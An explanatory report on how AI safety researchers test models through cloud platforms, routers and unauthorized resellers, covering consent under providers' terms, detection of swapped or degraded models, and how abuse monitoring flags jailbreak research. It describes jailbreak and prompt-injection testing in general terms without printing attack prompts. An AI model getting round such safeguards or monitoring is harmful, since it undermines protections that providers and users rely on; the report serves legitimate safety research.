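# Permission to test AI models through cloud platforms and resellers

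## How researchers reach AI models through intermediaries

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The company that trains a model, its developer, usually sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and get back an answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do this. Customers can also buy access from intermediaries, which are companies that sell access to models that other companies trained. Intermediaries include cloud platforms, routing services, hosting firms and some resellers that have no right to sell access.

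Safety researchers use the same channels. Part of their work is red teaming, or adversarial probing, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail to learn how they fail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order that defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A tester may try to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse (jailbreaking) or plant instructions in a document that the model will read (prompt injection). Most developers' terms do not allow this without permission, and an intermediary adds a second set of terms.

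Developers test their own models before release, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (Longpre, 2024) argues that outsiders should test them too, because pre-release tests go out of date. Developers keep training deployed models and adjusting their safeguards, and the public finds uses that nobody planned for. Few outsiders get privileged access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many independent organizations work through public APIs or get a short window before launch, rarely more than a few weeks, and anything deeper is at the developer's discretion. Researchers without an invitation have to use the public product, often in the form that an intermediary sells.

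### The path of one prompt

Suppose a researcher tests whether GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, refuses a dangerous request by sending the request through OpenRouter, a router that gives one account access to hundreds of models. The prompt is sent with an API key, a string that identifies the account. OpenRouter's software has to read the prompt to pass it on, so OpenRouter is the first company that can see or stop it. OpenRouter screens requests for child sexual abuse material. Safety classifiers, programs that sort text into harmless and suspect, can also flag a prompt while it is in memory. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* warns that this can happen even under zero data retention, an arrangement not to store the text. By default, OpenRouter keeps metadata (the time, the model and the number of tokens, which are word fragments) and stores the text itself only in certain cases.

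Next the router picks a host, the company whose computers will run the model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), an audit of models on OpenRouter, recorded GPT-4 coming from two hosts, OpenAI itself and Microsoft's Azure cloud. By default, OpenRouter favors cheaper hosts, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. In an example from OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, a host that charges $1 per million tokens is nine times as likely to get the request first as one that charges $3. If the chosen host returns an error, OpenRouter sends the prompt to another without interrupting the user. Prompts from the same experiment may therefore run on different companies' machines, and a single prompt may go to more than one company.

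The host normally sees the prompt too. It can apply its own filters and report an abusive account to the router. OpenRouter notes that each host also has its own policy on keeping and training on the data it receives. Some developers want to tell apart the individual users behind an account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes safety identifiers, coded labels that a business attaches to its users' requests so that misuse can be traced to one person and is less likely to get everyone else cut off. When OpenAI's monitoring suspects abuse, a mild first response described in OpenAI's *Safety checks* is to deliver the reply more slowly.

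The model processes the prompt only at this point, and its training may lead it to refuse. Its response returns by the same route, and OpenRouter deducts the host's price from credits the researcher bought in advance.

Using a cloud platform reduces the number of intermediaries but not the number of things that can block a prompt. Amazon Web Services (AWS)'s *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* lists three such things for Bedrock, its model service: refusals that the developer trained into the model, the developer's usage policy, and the platform's abuse detection. AWS concedes that these mechanisms cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate need. A careful researcher's prompt will often look exactly like an attacker's. Google's platform checks images sent to Anthropic's Claude models for child sexual abuse material, using a classifier separate from Anthropic's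 filters. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a blocked request returns the same status code as a successful one. Test software that looks only at the code would count the block as an answer. Even software that reads the reply needs to separate a refusal by the model from one by the platform, since only the model's refusal is evidence about the model.

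### Five kinds of intermediary

What differs most from one intermediary to another is who runs the model.

| Kind | Example | Who runs the model | Who bills the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Developer-run service sold through a cloud | Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, through its marketplace |
| Router | OpenRouter | Whichever host the router picks | OpenRouter |
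| Host of downloadable models | Llama 3.2 on Parasail | The host | The host, or a router in front of it |
| Unauthorized reseller | "Shadow APIs" | Often impossible to tell | The reseller |

On Bedrock, AWS operates the whole system that runs Claude and sets the usage limits, but Anthropic is the seller of Claude there, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. The same document names AWS as the seller of Alibaba's Qwen models. Google's Agent Platform also hosts Claude.

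Microsoft Foundry, the equivalent service on Azure, is hard to place in the table. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes two versions of Claude in Foundry, one on Azure's infrastructure and one on Anthropic's, with charges for Claude appearing on the Azure bill. Microsoft states that Anthropic, not Microsoft, operates even the version on Azure's infrastructure and is the data processor, the party that handles customers' data.

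The developer-run service, Claude Platform on AWS, makes that division explicit. AWS opened it to all customers on 11 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS checks the customer's identity and sends the bill, and Anthropic does the rest. Signing up creates a new Anthropic account for the organization and commits it to Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. Anthropic is the operator wherever the service runs. It now runs on AWS infrastructure, although workspaces created before 18 September 2026 may still run elsewhere. A customer can therefore use one AWS login to reach two Claude services with different operators.

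A router usually runs no models itself but connects customers to many companies that do. Bruckner found 342 models in OpenRouter's catalog in July 2026 and counted 53 hosts behind the 165 models chosen for the audit. Customers can also use their own key from a host, with OpenRouter only as the interface, and manage costs and limits directly with that host.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A hosting company can then serve the model without the developer's involvement. Such a host can usually read what customers send. Tinfoil is an exception. It runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware. DuckDuckGo, whose chat service uses Tinfoil, says that Tinfoil cannot see the prompts or the replies. This category overlaps with cloud platforms, since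 a platform that serves Qwen is also hosting a downloadable model.

Unauthorized resellers are harder to describe because most of them hide. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the name "shadow APIs" for services that sell access to developers' closed models using their own credentials, get around the developers' regional restrictions, and do not document where they send requests. OpenRouter falls outside the definition because it discloses its routing. The team identified 17 shadow APIs, 15 of them run by individuals whose identity nobody could verify. Four had closed by the time of writing. Researchers are among the customers. In accepted papers from two major 2024 conferences, the team found 92 projects with public code that called a language model's API, and traced 21 of them to at least one shadow API. They then searched other public code for the shadow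 APIs' addresses, which brought the total to 187 papers.

### Why test through an intermediary

Much of the appeal of intermediaries is convenience. Bruckner collected 326,047 responses from 165 models through one OpenRouter account and personally paid the $34.44 bill. Accessing the models directly would have meant opening accounts with dozens of companies.

An institution such as a university or hospital may use a cloud platform because its existing contract with AWS or Microsoft lets it add Claude without a new supplier. Some Microsoft customers can also count their Claude usage toward an amount they have already promised to spend on Azure. Anthropic directs organizations to Bedrock if they need certain US government security certifications or need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

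Using an intermediary does not necessarily save money. Claude Platform on AWS costs the same as Anthropic's own API, according to AWS's *Claude Platform*. OpenRouter adds no markup to the hosts' prices, but charges a 5.5% fee when a customer buys credits. Savings are more likely with downloadable models, because several hosts may offer the same one. Shadow APIs have a reputation for discounts, but Zhang and colleagues found one charging about seven times the official rate for a Gemini model.

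The best scientific reason to test a model through an intermediary is that many people use it that way. If a clinic's software calls Claude on Bedrock, its staff get Claude with Bedrock's settings and protections, and a test on Anthropic's own service would examine a somewhat different product. Researchers may also have no other practical way to test the largest downloadable models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) pointed out in *Model Equality Testing* that most users had to rely on outside hosts for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because it was too big for them to run themselves.

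### Knowing which model answered

A test run through an intermediary shows how that intermediary's version of the model behaves, which may differ from the developer's version. The host may have quantized the weights, storing each number less precisely to save money. It may have changed the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks words, or added a system prompt (standing instructions) to every request. It may also have added a filter or be serving a cheaper model under the advertised name. The researcher receives only text, which may not reveal any of these changes.

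Gao and colleagues turned this into a statistical question: do replies from an endpoint, meaning one model at one host, come from the same distribution as replies from the published weights? They sampled both on the same prompts and computed a distance,

$$D = E[k(p,p')] + E[k(q,q')] - 2E[k(p,q)],$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are replies from the reference model, $q$ and $q'$ are replies from the host, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. If the host serves the reference model, its replies should resemble the reference replies as much as those resemble one another, and $D$ should be close to zero. In simulations the test caught a range of known alterations with a median probability of 77.4%, using about ten samples per prompt.

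In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints, covering four Llama models at nine companies. The prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages, with coding and instruction tasks added for the two smaller models. An endpoint failed only if its output differed from that of both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity failed on all four models and Amazon Bedrock on three, while Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed on every model tested. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses. According to the paper, no host learned of the results before publication. Some differences were large, with Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test could not identify the cause of the differences. The results are now two years old, so they are better evidence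 that the problem exists than a guide to any current service.

Bruckner's audit of July 2026 used a much cheaper signal. When asked for "a random number between 1 and 100", each model gives some numbers more often than others, so the spread of its one-word answers works as a fingerprint. The audit gave each model ten such tasks in four languages, mostly 30 times each, and scored the difference between two sets of answers from 0 to 1. The median difference was 0.227 for 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, and 0.463 for different models. Ten of the 34 pairs differed more than the closest 5% of different-model pairs did. That is a fairly low threshold, and crossing it is a reason to look more closely rather than proof of a swap. Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as innocent explanations and makes no claim about intent. Still, some pairs differed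 substantially. Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare and on Parasail differed by 0.716, and GPT-4 from OpenAI and from Azure, a reputable host, differed by 0.392.

Much of this is ordinary variation, judging by *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies that examined hosts of two downloadable models on OpenRouter. Using the hosts' documentation and a short probe, it set aside ten endpoints that served weights at roughly 4-bit precision, inserted their own system prompt, or ignored the customer's temperature setting, which controls randomness. It treated the remaining 26 as honest, but even those chose their own sampling defaults, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a host with a single reference setup can mistake such choices for fraud. If the auditor loosens the test to allow for them, it may miss real substitutions. Versions of Gao and colleagues' test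 and of one other, adjusted in this way, never caught a host that answered 10% of 200 requests with a substitute model. *API-TAIL*'s own method caught that rate of substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never caught it in one setting where the substitute was a previous release of the same model. The researchers constructed these mixtures themselves, so the figures measure how well the detector works, not how often hosts cheat.

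Quantization alone is also hard to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared a small Qwen model at 4-bit and 16-bit precision and found that detection depended on the model and the question asked. A few developers' models have dedicated checks. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions one of these, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which is for outside deployments of Kimi models.

The most direct evidence for safety research comes from the shadow APIs. Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared 24 endpoints, covering eight models at three of these resellers, with the official services. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the replies to a library of known models. On test endpoints whose true model the team knew, the tool was right 96% of the time. Eleven of the 24 reseller endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than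 the one advertised. For four of the eleven, the best match came from a different developer. For example, "GPT-5" matched GLM-4, a small open model. The other seven matched a related model or another version from the same developer, which is a milder failure.

The team also sent harmful requests from two standard benchmarks, using four published attacks, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attack scored 0.90 on Google's own service and about 0.67 at all three resellers. Anyone testing through a reseller would therefore have reported that the model was safer than it is on Google's service. The evidence for errors in the other direction was weaker. GPT-5-mini's score under one attack rose only from 0.02 to 0.04 at one reseller.

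The Gemini case is more troubling because the fingerprint matched. All three resellers appeared to be serving Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions still fell from 83.82% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money, but they could not confirm it. Confirming a model's identity therefore does not show that it behaves as it does on the developer's service. Price did not predict the loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, though this is a small sample.

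Researchers can reduce the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the exact endpoint, the claimed version and the date, repeating identity checks throughout a study, and keeping the raw responses. On a router, fixing the host also helps. OpenRouter stops balancing requests by price once a customer specifies an order of hosts, and Genkit's *OpenRouter plugin* documents a setting that restricts requests to hosts serving a stated precision. Bruckner ran checks that consisted of ordinary questions within a paid quota, and for that reason thinks such checks need no special permission. A stronger check is to repeat the adversarial test on the developer's own service and see whether the weakness is still there. This needs permission, and the intermediary's approval may not cover it.

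## Whose permission counts

Authorization is permission from someone entitled to give it, covering a stated activity on a stated system. On a developer's own service, one company can give that permission. A cloud platform or reseller adds at least one more company with its own terms, and permission from one company does not bind the other.

### What authorization is not

Suppose a researcher with a working API key wants to send Claude several hundred published jailbreak prompts and count how many it refuses. The key shows only that the account is active, not that the test is permitted. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may use the service only in line with the terms, which include Anthropic's usage policy.

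A company may also approve a purpose, such as academic research, without specifying the methods. Academic research could include measuring how well Claude summarizes court rulings or trying to get it to give instructions for making a nerve agent. A company could agree to the first test without agreeing to the second.

Loosened safeguards cause similar confusion. Microsoft approves some customers for modified content filtering, but its content rules apply "regardless of content filter settings". A weaker filter therefore doesn't give a customer permission to generate the forbidden text it lets through.

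Finally, a company can promise to limit how it responds to a test. It may promise not to sue (a legal safe harbor) but still close the account, or promise not to ban the researcher (a technical safe harbor) but remain free to sue. Neither promise amounts to consent or binds any other company in the chain. Authorization should in principle make both promises unnecessary, since an authorized test does not break the rules of the company that authorized it. However, Microsoft reserves the right in its Security Testing Rules of Engagement to interrupt an attack in progress even if it is part of a valid test.

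### Two contracts on Bedrock

A customer who uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock has agreements with both AWS and Anthropic. In its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) bars customers from using its AI services to "intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality" and from prompting a model to act in ways that violate AWS's policies. Both bans cover other developers' models on the platform, and AWS makes no exception for research. The first ban applies to jailbreak tests whatever their motive, because anyone running one intends to get past the safeguards. Asking harmful questions plainly and counting the refusals circumvents nothing, but it is still a gray area, since a researcher who gets a harmful answer has arguably prompted the model to violate AWS's policies.

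The more natural reading of AWS's Service Terms is that customers may measure its services by any means its Responsible AI Policy allows. The best argument that AWS already permits such tests is that the terms allow "benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations" of its services (AWS, 2026), and counting successful jailbreaks is a kind of evaluation. But the same terms separately require customers to follow the policy, and the benchmark clause does not exempt them from it.

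The benchmark clause would also be awkward for safety researchers to rely on, because anyone who discloses a benchmark must include all the information necessary to replicate it. For a jailbreak study, that would presumably include the attack prompts, which many researchers would rather withhold until the weakness is fixed. A clause separate from the ban on jailbreaks forbids attempts to reproduce the training data of AWS's AI services, including Bedrock, so it would conflict with a study of whether a model has memorized private text.

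The customer also has a separate agreement with Anthropic. AWS publishes a copy, dated 18 August 2025, on its page of third-party terms. The agreement's rules on use match those in Anthropic's direct terms, so a researcher who moves from Anthropic's API to Bedrock must follow AWS's rules as well as Anthropic's. Customers must follow the usage policy and answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and what they are doing. They may not reverse engineer the service, which could affect researchers trying to work out how a safeguard operates.

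Neither copy of the contract includes a testing exception in these restrictions, so permission would have to come from the usage policy or from Anthropic directly. Anthropic can update its terms by posting a new version, which usually takes effect after 30 days, but any other change must be in writing and signed by both parties. One could argue that consent to a single test does not change the contract and so needs no signature, but a signed document avoids that dispute. Anthropic does not waive a right by failing to enforce it, so a researcher who has run jailbreaks for months without hearing from Anthropic still does not have permission.

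AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models itself, so the customer has no contract with Alibaba for the service. However, AWS adds each Qwen model's license to its own terms, and AWS's ban on circumventing safeguards still applies. These terms are for the standard Bedrock catalog. The same model may come with a different agreement on Bedrock Marketplace, which AWS also runs, so a permission that names only "Qwen on Bedrock" may not make clear which offering it covers.

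Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS under its own terms, so Anthropic's consent is clearly necessary. AWS's consent may be necessary too. The AWS Responsible AI Policy covers AI services "that we provide", and it is debatable whether that includes a service another company runs.

### Microsoft's exception for testing

Microsoft gives researchers more to work with. The April 2025 version of its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct contains a "limited exception", under which customers may generate content that the code would otherwise forbid. One permitted reason is to evaluate and test Microsoft's generative AI services, as far as the company's rules for penetration testing allow. (Penetration testing is a simulated attack on a computer system, meant to find its weaknesses.)

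Under its current testing rules, Microsoft encourages attempts to bypass an AI model's restrictions, including those in its system prompt. Testers must stay within their own tenant, the part of the cloud reserved for one customer, or within assets they have explicit authorization to test. They must also report any vulnerability they find. The rules prohibit extracting training data or model weights and running automated tests that generate excessive traffic.

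The exception may be less useful to academics than it first appears, because customers may use the harmful content only for their own internal evaluation and reporting. A paper might be able to report the share of attacks that succeeded, but reprinting the model's worst answers would seem to fall outside the exception.

Microsoft's general contract creates another conflict, because it forbids what looks like the same act the company encourages. The Acceptable Use Policy in *For Online Services* prohibits attempts to gain unauthorized access to a service or disrupt it, "including by intentionally evading or disrupting restrictions in Metaprompts" (Microsoft's name for system prompts).

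The ban and the testing rules can be reconciled, since the ban is mainly about unauthorized access and the rules could provide the authorization. That reading is plausible but uncertain, because under Microsoft's testing rules customers remain subject to the terms under which they bought the service, and the limited exception applies to the code of conduct, not the Acceptable Use Policy. A researcher could make a decent case from the published documents, but written confirmation from Microsoft would be worth having.

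The position is worse for models that Microsoft neither provides nor sells. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records a June 2026 clarification that the code of conduct applies to these models too. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by a software licensing specialist, describes a clause added in July that classes them as "Non-Microsoft Products" in general but as Microsoft AI services for the purposes of the code.

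Claude in Microsoft Foundry probably belongs in this group, since Anthropic operates it. If so, customers who test it are bound by the code's restrictions but may not be covered by its exception, which depends on the testing rules. Those rules cover only products and services that Microsoft owns or manages. The developer's terms also apply, and Microsoft may have no say over them. In a 2024 copy of its customer agreement, Microsoft states that it "is not a party to the terms between Customer and the Publisher".

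### "The intermediary approved my test, so it is authorized"

A researcher who has been through an intermediary's approval process may feel that the matter is closed. OpenRouter, for example, has a procedure for approving red teaming. The inference from approval to authorization needs four premises:

1. The intermediary approved the test.
2. The intermediary can speak for the developer.
3. The approval covers the techniques that the researcher will use.
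4. The approval covers every host that may receive the prompts.

It is usually easier to check whether the intermediary approved anything than to check the other premises. Approval can still be unclear, because a support agent who sends an encouraging reply may have no power to waive the company's terms.

#### Speaking for the developer

Under the published terms, AWS cannot give permission on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock and has its own contract with the customer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, its automated checks may cover violations of its own policies or those of the companies whose models it offers, but enforcing another company's policies does not by itself give AWS the power to waive them.

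The researcher's best reply is that AWS looks like Anthropic's agent. It runs the model, presents Anthropic's terms, checks for violations and sends the bill. Many legal systems recognize apparent authority, under which a company may have to honor an agreement someone made in its name if it allowed that person to appear to represent it. But the customer's belief in that authority has to be reasonable, which is harder to argue here because AWS's page lists Anthropic as the seller and reproduces the clause about signed changes. The argument would be stronger against a developer that let an intermediary sell its model without showing customers separate terms.

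An intermediary might also have a private agreement with the developer that lets it approve tests. The public terms do not rule this out, and a researcher can ask the intermediary to confirm it in writing. AWS is the seller of Qwen on Bedrock, so its approval may be enough if the test also complies with the model's license.

An unauthorized reseller of Anthropic's services has no permission of its own to pass on, because Anthropic forbids customers to resell them without express approval.

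#### Covering the technique

The person who approved "red teaming" may have pictured something different from what the researcher does. The term could cover a few dozen handwritten prompts, an automated search that sends a hundred thousand, or an attempt to recover training data. Microsoft, for example, encourages attempts to bypass a model's restrictions but forbids extracting its training data and generating excessive traffic.

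A company that approves red teaming should expect the methods commonly used in the field, so it would be unfair to approve a jailbreak study and then object that the researcher tried to jailbreak the model. The researcher's defense is much weaker for methods that the company's own rules specifically forbid, because a general approval does not obviously override a specific ban. Permission to produce a harmful answer also does not necessarily include permission to publish it, as Microsoft's limit to internal use shows. An approval that names the methods, the rough number of requests and the intended use of the outputs leaves less room for dispute.

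#### Covering every host

A router may send the prompts to a company that the researcher never asked for permission. OpenRouter, for example, can send GPT-4 prompts to OpenAI or to Microsoft's Azure, so a researcher with only OpenAI's consent could end up testing the model on Microsoft's computers.

The simplest approach is to send all requests to one host, which OpenRouter allows, and get that company's consent. This works as long as the researcher also turns off OpenRouter's automatic switching to other hosts.

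A researcher who has a contract only with the router arguably cannot break the host's terms, unless the router's terms require its users to follow the hosts' rules as well. Even then, the router may not be free to approve the test. AWS forbids its customers to circumvent safeguards or to "facilitate or allow others" to do so. A company that offers its own users a model it rents on Bedrock would therefore break its agreement with AWS by approving a jailbreak test.

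Microsoft likewise does not let Azure customers resell Azure services as such. They may build a product on Azure and open it to others, but they must make sure that those users comply with Microsoft's terms. An intermediary like this cannot grant a researcher permissions it does not have. If it tries, the host may act against its account, cutting off the researcher and everyone else who relies on it.

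### The same test on four channels

The table below applies this to one test, in which a researcher sends 500 published jailbreak prompts to a model and counts the refusals. It assumes that no exception or private agreement already covers the test. The cloud platform has two rows because the answer depends on who sells the model.

| Channel | Example | Whose consent the test needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
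| Developer's own service | Claude through Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic both sells and runs the service |
| Cloud platform, sold by the developer | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic and AWS | The customer has an agreement with each |
| Cloud platform, sold by the platform | Qwen on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS is the seller, though Alibaba's license also applies |
| Router | GPT-4 through OpenRouter | OpenRouter and each host that may receive the prompts, here OpenAI and Microsoft | The router may choose either host |
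| Self-hosted open model | Qwen on the researcher's own computer | Nobody, if the license allows the use | No other company runs the model |

If a researcher restricts OpenRouter to one host, only permission from OpenRouter and that host counts. The researcher should still check whether the host's agreement includes the developer's terms.

Self-hosting needs the least permission, but it shows the researcher only how Qwen's weights respond to the prompts. It does not test the filters that AWS puts around Qwen on Bedrock. Researchers also cannot self-host closed models such as Claude.

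### The precedent of cloud penetration testing

Cloud companies faced a similar problem well before they sold access to language models. Customers wanted to attack their own websites and servers to find weak points, but those servers were in the cloud companies' data centers. When AWS announced its first procedure for permitting such tests, it explained that they normally violated its Acceptable Use Policy because they were "often indistinguishable from real attacks". The procedure let customers tell AWS about a test in advance so that it would not respond as if their servers were under attack. Jailbreak tests raise much the same difficulty, since a researcher's prompt can look just like an attacker's.

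The rules later loosened. Since 15 June 2017, Microsoft has not required customers to get approval before penetration testing their own Azure resources. AWS likewise lets customers test resources on their own accounts without asking. For some other exercises, including red team events, it asks customers to submit a request describing the plan, its risks and the desired outcome.

A paying Bedrock customer may not be able to test Claude on the same basis, because AWS's permission has always depended on what the customer is attacking. In the March 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing*, customers could test eight kinds of service without approval, including rented virtual machines (EC2), databases and web application environments. None was an AI service, but this alone proves little because Bedrock did not yet exist. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* shows that the company still limits the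 permission to listed services, and AWS treats unlisted services as excluded. For example, it does not support any customer penetration tests of its contact-center product, Amazon Connect Customer, and cites the product's absence from the list as a reason.

More important for Bedrock, AWS's current guidance bars customers from conducting security assessments of "AWS services themselves". A company that rents a virtual machine controls the software on it and can consent to an attack on that software, but a company that calls Claude on Bedrock controls only its prompts and any application it has built around the model. The model and the platform's filters belong to others, and many other customers depend on them.

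Testing a single product can require permission from more than one party. If a hospital builds a patient chatbot with Claude on Bedrock and hires a security firm to attack it, the hospital can authorize tests of its login page and of how the chatbot handles patient records. It cannot give permission on behalf of AWS and Anthropic for attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, even though the firm would make those attempts in the same chat window it uses to test record handling.

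One can object that jailbreaking is less dangerous to other customers than an ordinary penetration test. A clumsy attack on a server may also affect neighboring servers, whereas a jailbreak normally affects only the tester's own conversation. On this view, cloud companies should treat a conversation with a model much like a rented virtual machine and let customers attack it freely.

The objection is strong as far as disruption goes, but testing raises other concerns. A jailbreak that works in one account will probably work in others, and a successful test may produce dangerous text even if nobody else's service suffers. These are reasons for conditions on testing, such as limits on what researchers do with the output. They do not show that a general permission is impossible, and Microsoft's testing rules suggest that it is feasible, at least for models that the cloud company controls. AWS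 has not extended its permission in this way.

When a third party, such as a consulting firm, does penetration testing on a customer's Azure resources, Microsoft requires explicit written authorization from the resource owner and does not give it on the owner's behalf. By the same principle, a researcher testing Claude on a cloud platform would need to seek permission from both Anthropic and the platform. Microsoft also advises testers to keep their authorization documents at hand, because its automated systems sometimes flag legitimate tests.

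AWS's 2022 policy made resellers responsible for their customers' security testing, including tests that went wrong. It did not let resellers approve tests or expand anyone's rights. Customers who bought AWS services through a reseller were still banned from assessing AWS's own services.

The older permission fits one kind of AI test fairly well. A researcher can download Qwen's weights and run them on a machine rented through EC2, which was on the 2022 list of services open to testing. AWS's Responsible AI Policy covers AI services and models that AWS provides, so it would not seem to apply when AWS supplies only the machine. The researcher still has to follow Qwen's license and AWS's general acceptable use rules, but needs no one else's consent to try to break the model's safeguards.

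## How research traffic leads to account bans

The researcher risks account enforcement if they send the 500 jailbreak prompts to a hosted model without everyone's consent, or with the consent of someone who never told the abuse team. Software scores the prompts as they arrive, probably without anyone reading them, and a high enough score can lead to a warning, a limit, a suspension or a ban.

### From a flag to a suspension

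Amazon Bedrock starts with automated checks. For two models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS employees may also read the prompts that a classifier flags. If a check finds a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the account and ask what the customer is doing. It can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the terms or doesn't answer. At a university, that address may belong to an IT office or to a professor who has since left, so a graduate student could lose access without ever seeing the email.

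Microsoft describes its process in the most detail, at least for Azure OpenAI, the service that gives Azure customers access to OpenAI's models. In the July 2025 version, classifiers first label harmful prompts and replies by category and severity. A second system then scores patterns across the customer's use. A large volume of severe content raises the score, as does conduct that looks intentional, such as "recurring jailbreak attempts". Another AI model usually reviews the flagged material, and an employee may step in when the automated result is too uncertain. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before a suspension, except in severe or recurring cases.

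That exception could cover most safety research, because a jailbreak study consists of recurring jailbreak attempts. Microsoft encourages such attempts in its testing rules but treats them as a sign of bad intent in its monitoring. Its description of the monitoring mentions no exemption for customers who follow those rules.

On Google's Agent Platform, Google employees may read flagged prompts and may contact the customer for clarification, but Google does not commit to either. If the customer fails to address the behavior, or if the abuse is severe or recurring, Google may cut off access to the Agent Platform or to Google Cloud services more generally. Google monitors the models it calls "Advanced AI", which include every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, more closely by logging all prompts and replies and running automated investigation tools over them. The later steps are the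 same as for other models.

OpenRouter publishes penalties for red teaming without its prior approval, but no procedure. The penalties may include bans by individual hosts, restrictions on models, or a ban from the whole platform. OpenRouter presents approval partly as a way to coordinate with hosts so that they don't flag the account, which implies that nobody will defend a researcher without approval if a host complains.

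| Channel | Notice to the customer | Chance to respond | Widest sanction named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Possible email to the account's address | By answering the email | All of Bedrock |
| Azure OpenAI | Email after review confirms abuse | Usually, but not for severe or recurring abuse | Azure OpenAI |
| Google's Agent Platform | Possible request for clarification | If Google asks | Google Cloud services |
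| OpenRouter | None described | None described | The whole platform |

The four companies' guides set no deadline for the customer's reply or the company's decision. They don't commit the companies to identifying the offending prompts, and they mention no formal appeal, although AWS invites customers with questions to contact its support staff. A large university may have negotiated better terms in its own contract.

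Developers used to be just as vague. Klyman reports in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Anthropic now lets banned users appeal, but this might not help a customer suspended by AWS, because AWS decides for itself who may use Bedrock.

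### Why the prompt does not settle it

A researcher and an attacker may copy the same jailbreak from the same published collection, so a classifier given only the text cannot tell them apart. Other research can look alarming even without a jailbreak. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects that included radicalization and child sexual abuse. It found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. The finding is useful because all three products are widely used, but the prompts behind it would worry any abuse team.

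Stating a research purpose in the prompt doesn't help much, because an abuser can type the same thing. It may even do harm. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, an informal test of older models, added that phrase to a harmless paraphrasing task and found that some models refused more often. The test measured refusals, not bans, but it gives little reason to expect software to take a stated research purpose at face value.

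An account's wider pattern of use provides more evidence, though much of it counts against the researcher. Someone who wants a harmful answer may stop after getting one, while a researcher sends every prompt in the collection, on unrelated crimes, and then repeats the whole set to get a reliable rate. An experienced reviewer might recognize this as a benchmark, but a score based on frequency and severity would just go up.

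Companies also consider whether a customer is hiding something. In 2026 Anthropic blocked several researchers whose work with Claude might have been relevant to bioweapons. They had reportedly got around its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that Anthropic did not know whether they meant to develop a dangerous pathogen. They were biologists rather than safeguard testers, but the same reasoning could hurt a safety researcher who has concealed nothing, because a developer that gets a prompt through a router may see only the router's account, without the name, university or research plan that would have made the prompt look less suspicious.

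### A worked example

How often would a flag catch a researcher? The numbers below are invented. A platform has a million customer accounts, of which 200 belong to researchers running jailbreak tests and 2,000 to people seeking harmful help. The classifier flags 90% of both groups, since they send similar prompts, and 0.1% of everyone else by mistake. Researchers' share of the flagged accounts is then

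$$\frac{200 \times 0.9}{200 \times 0.9 + 2{,}000 \times 0.9 + 997{,}800 \times 0.001} = \frac{180}{2{,}978} \approx 6\%.$$

Now suppose the platform lets researchers register before they start, and 120 of the 200 do. Twenty abusers also register by giving a false story.

| Group | Accounts | Flagged | Flagged and registered | Flagged and not registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 180 | 108 | 72 |
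| Abusers | 2,000 | 1,800 | 18 | 1,782 |
| Everyone else | 997,800 | 998 | 0 | 998 |
| Researchers' share | 0.02% | 6% | 86% | 2.5% |

Without the register, if a company bans every flagged account, only 6% of its bans are mistakes about researchers, but nine out of ten researchers lose their accounts. This difference may be part of the reason that companies and researchers disagree about how serious the problem is.

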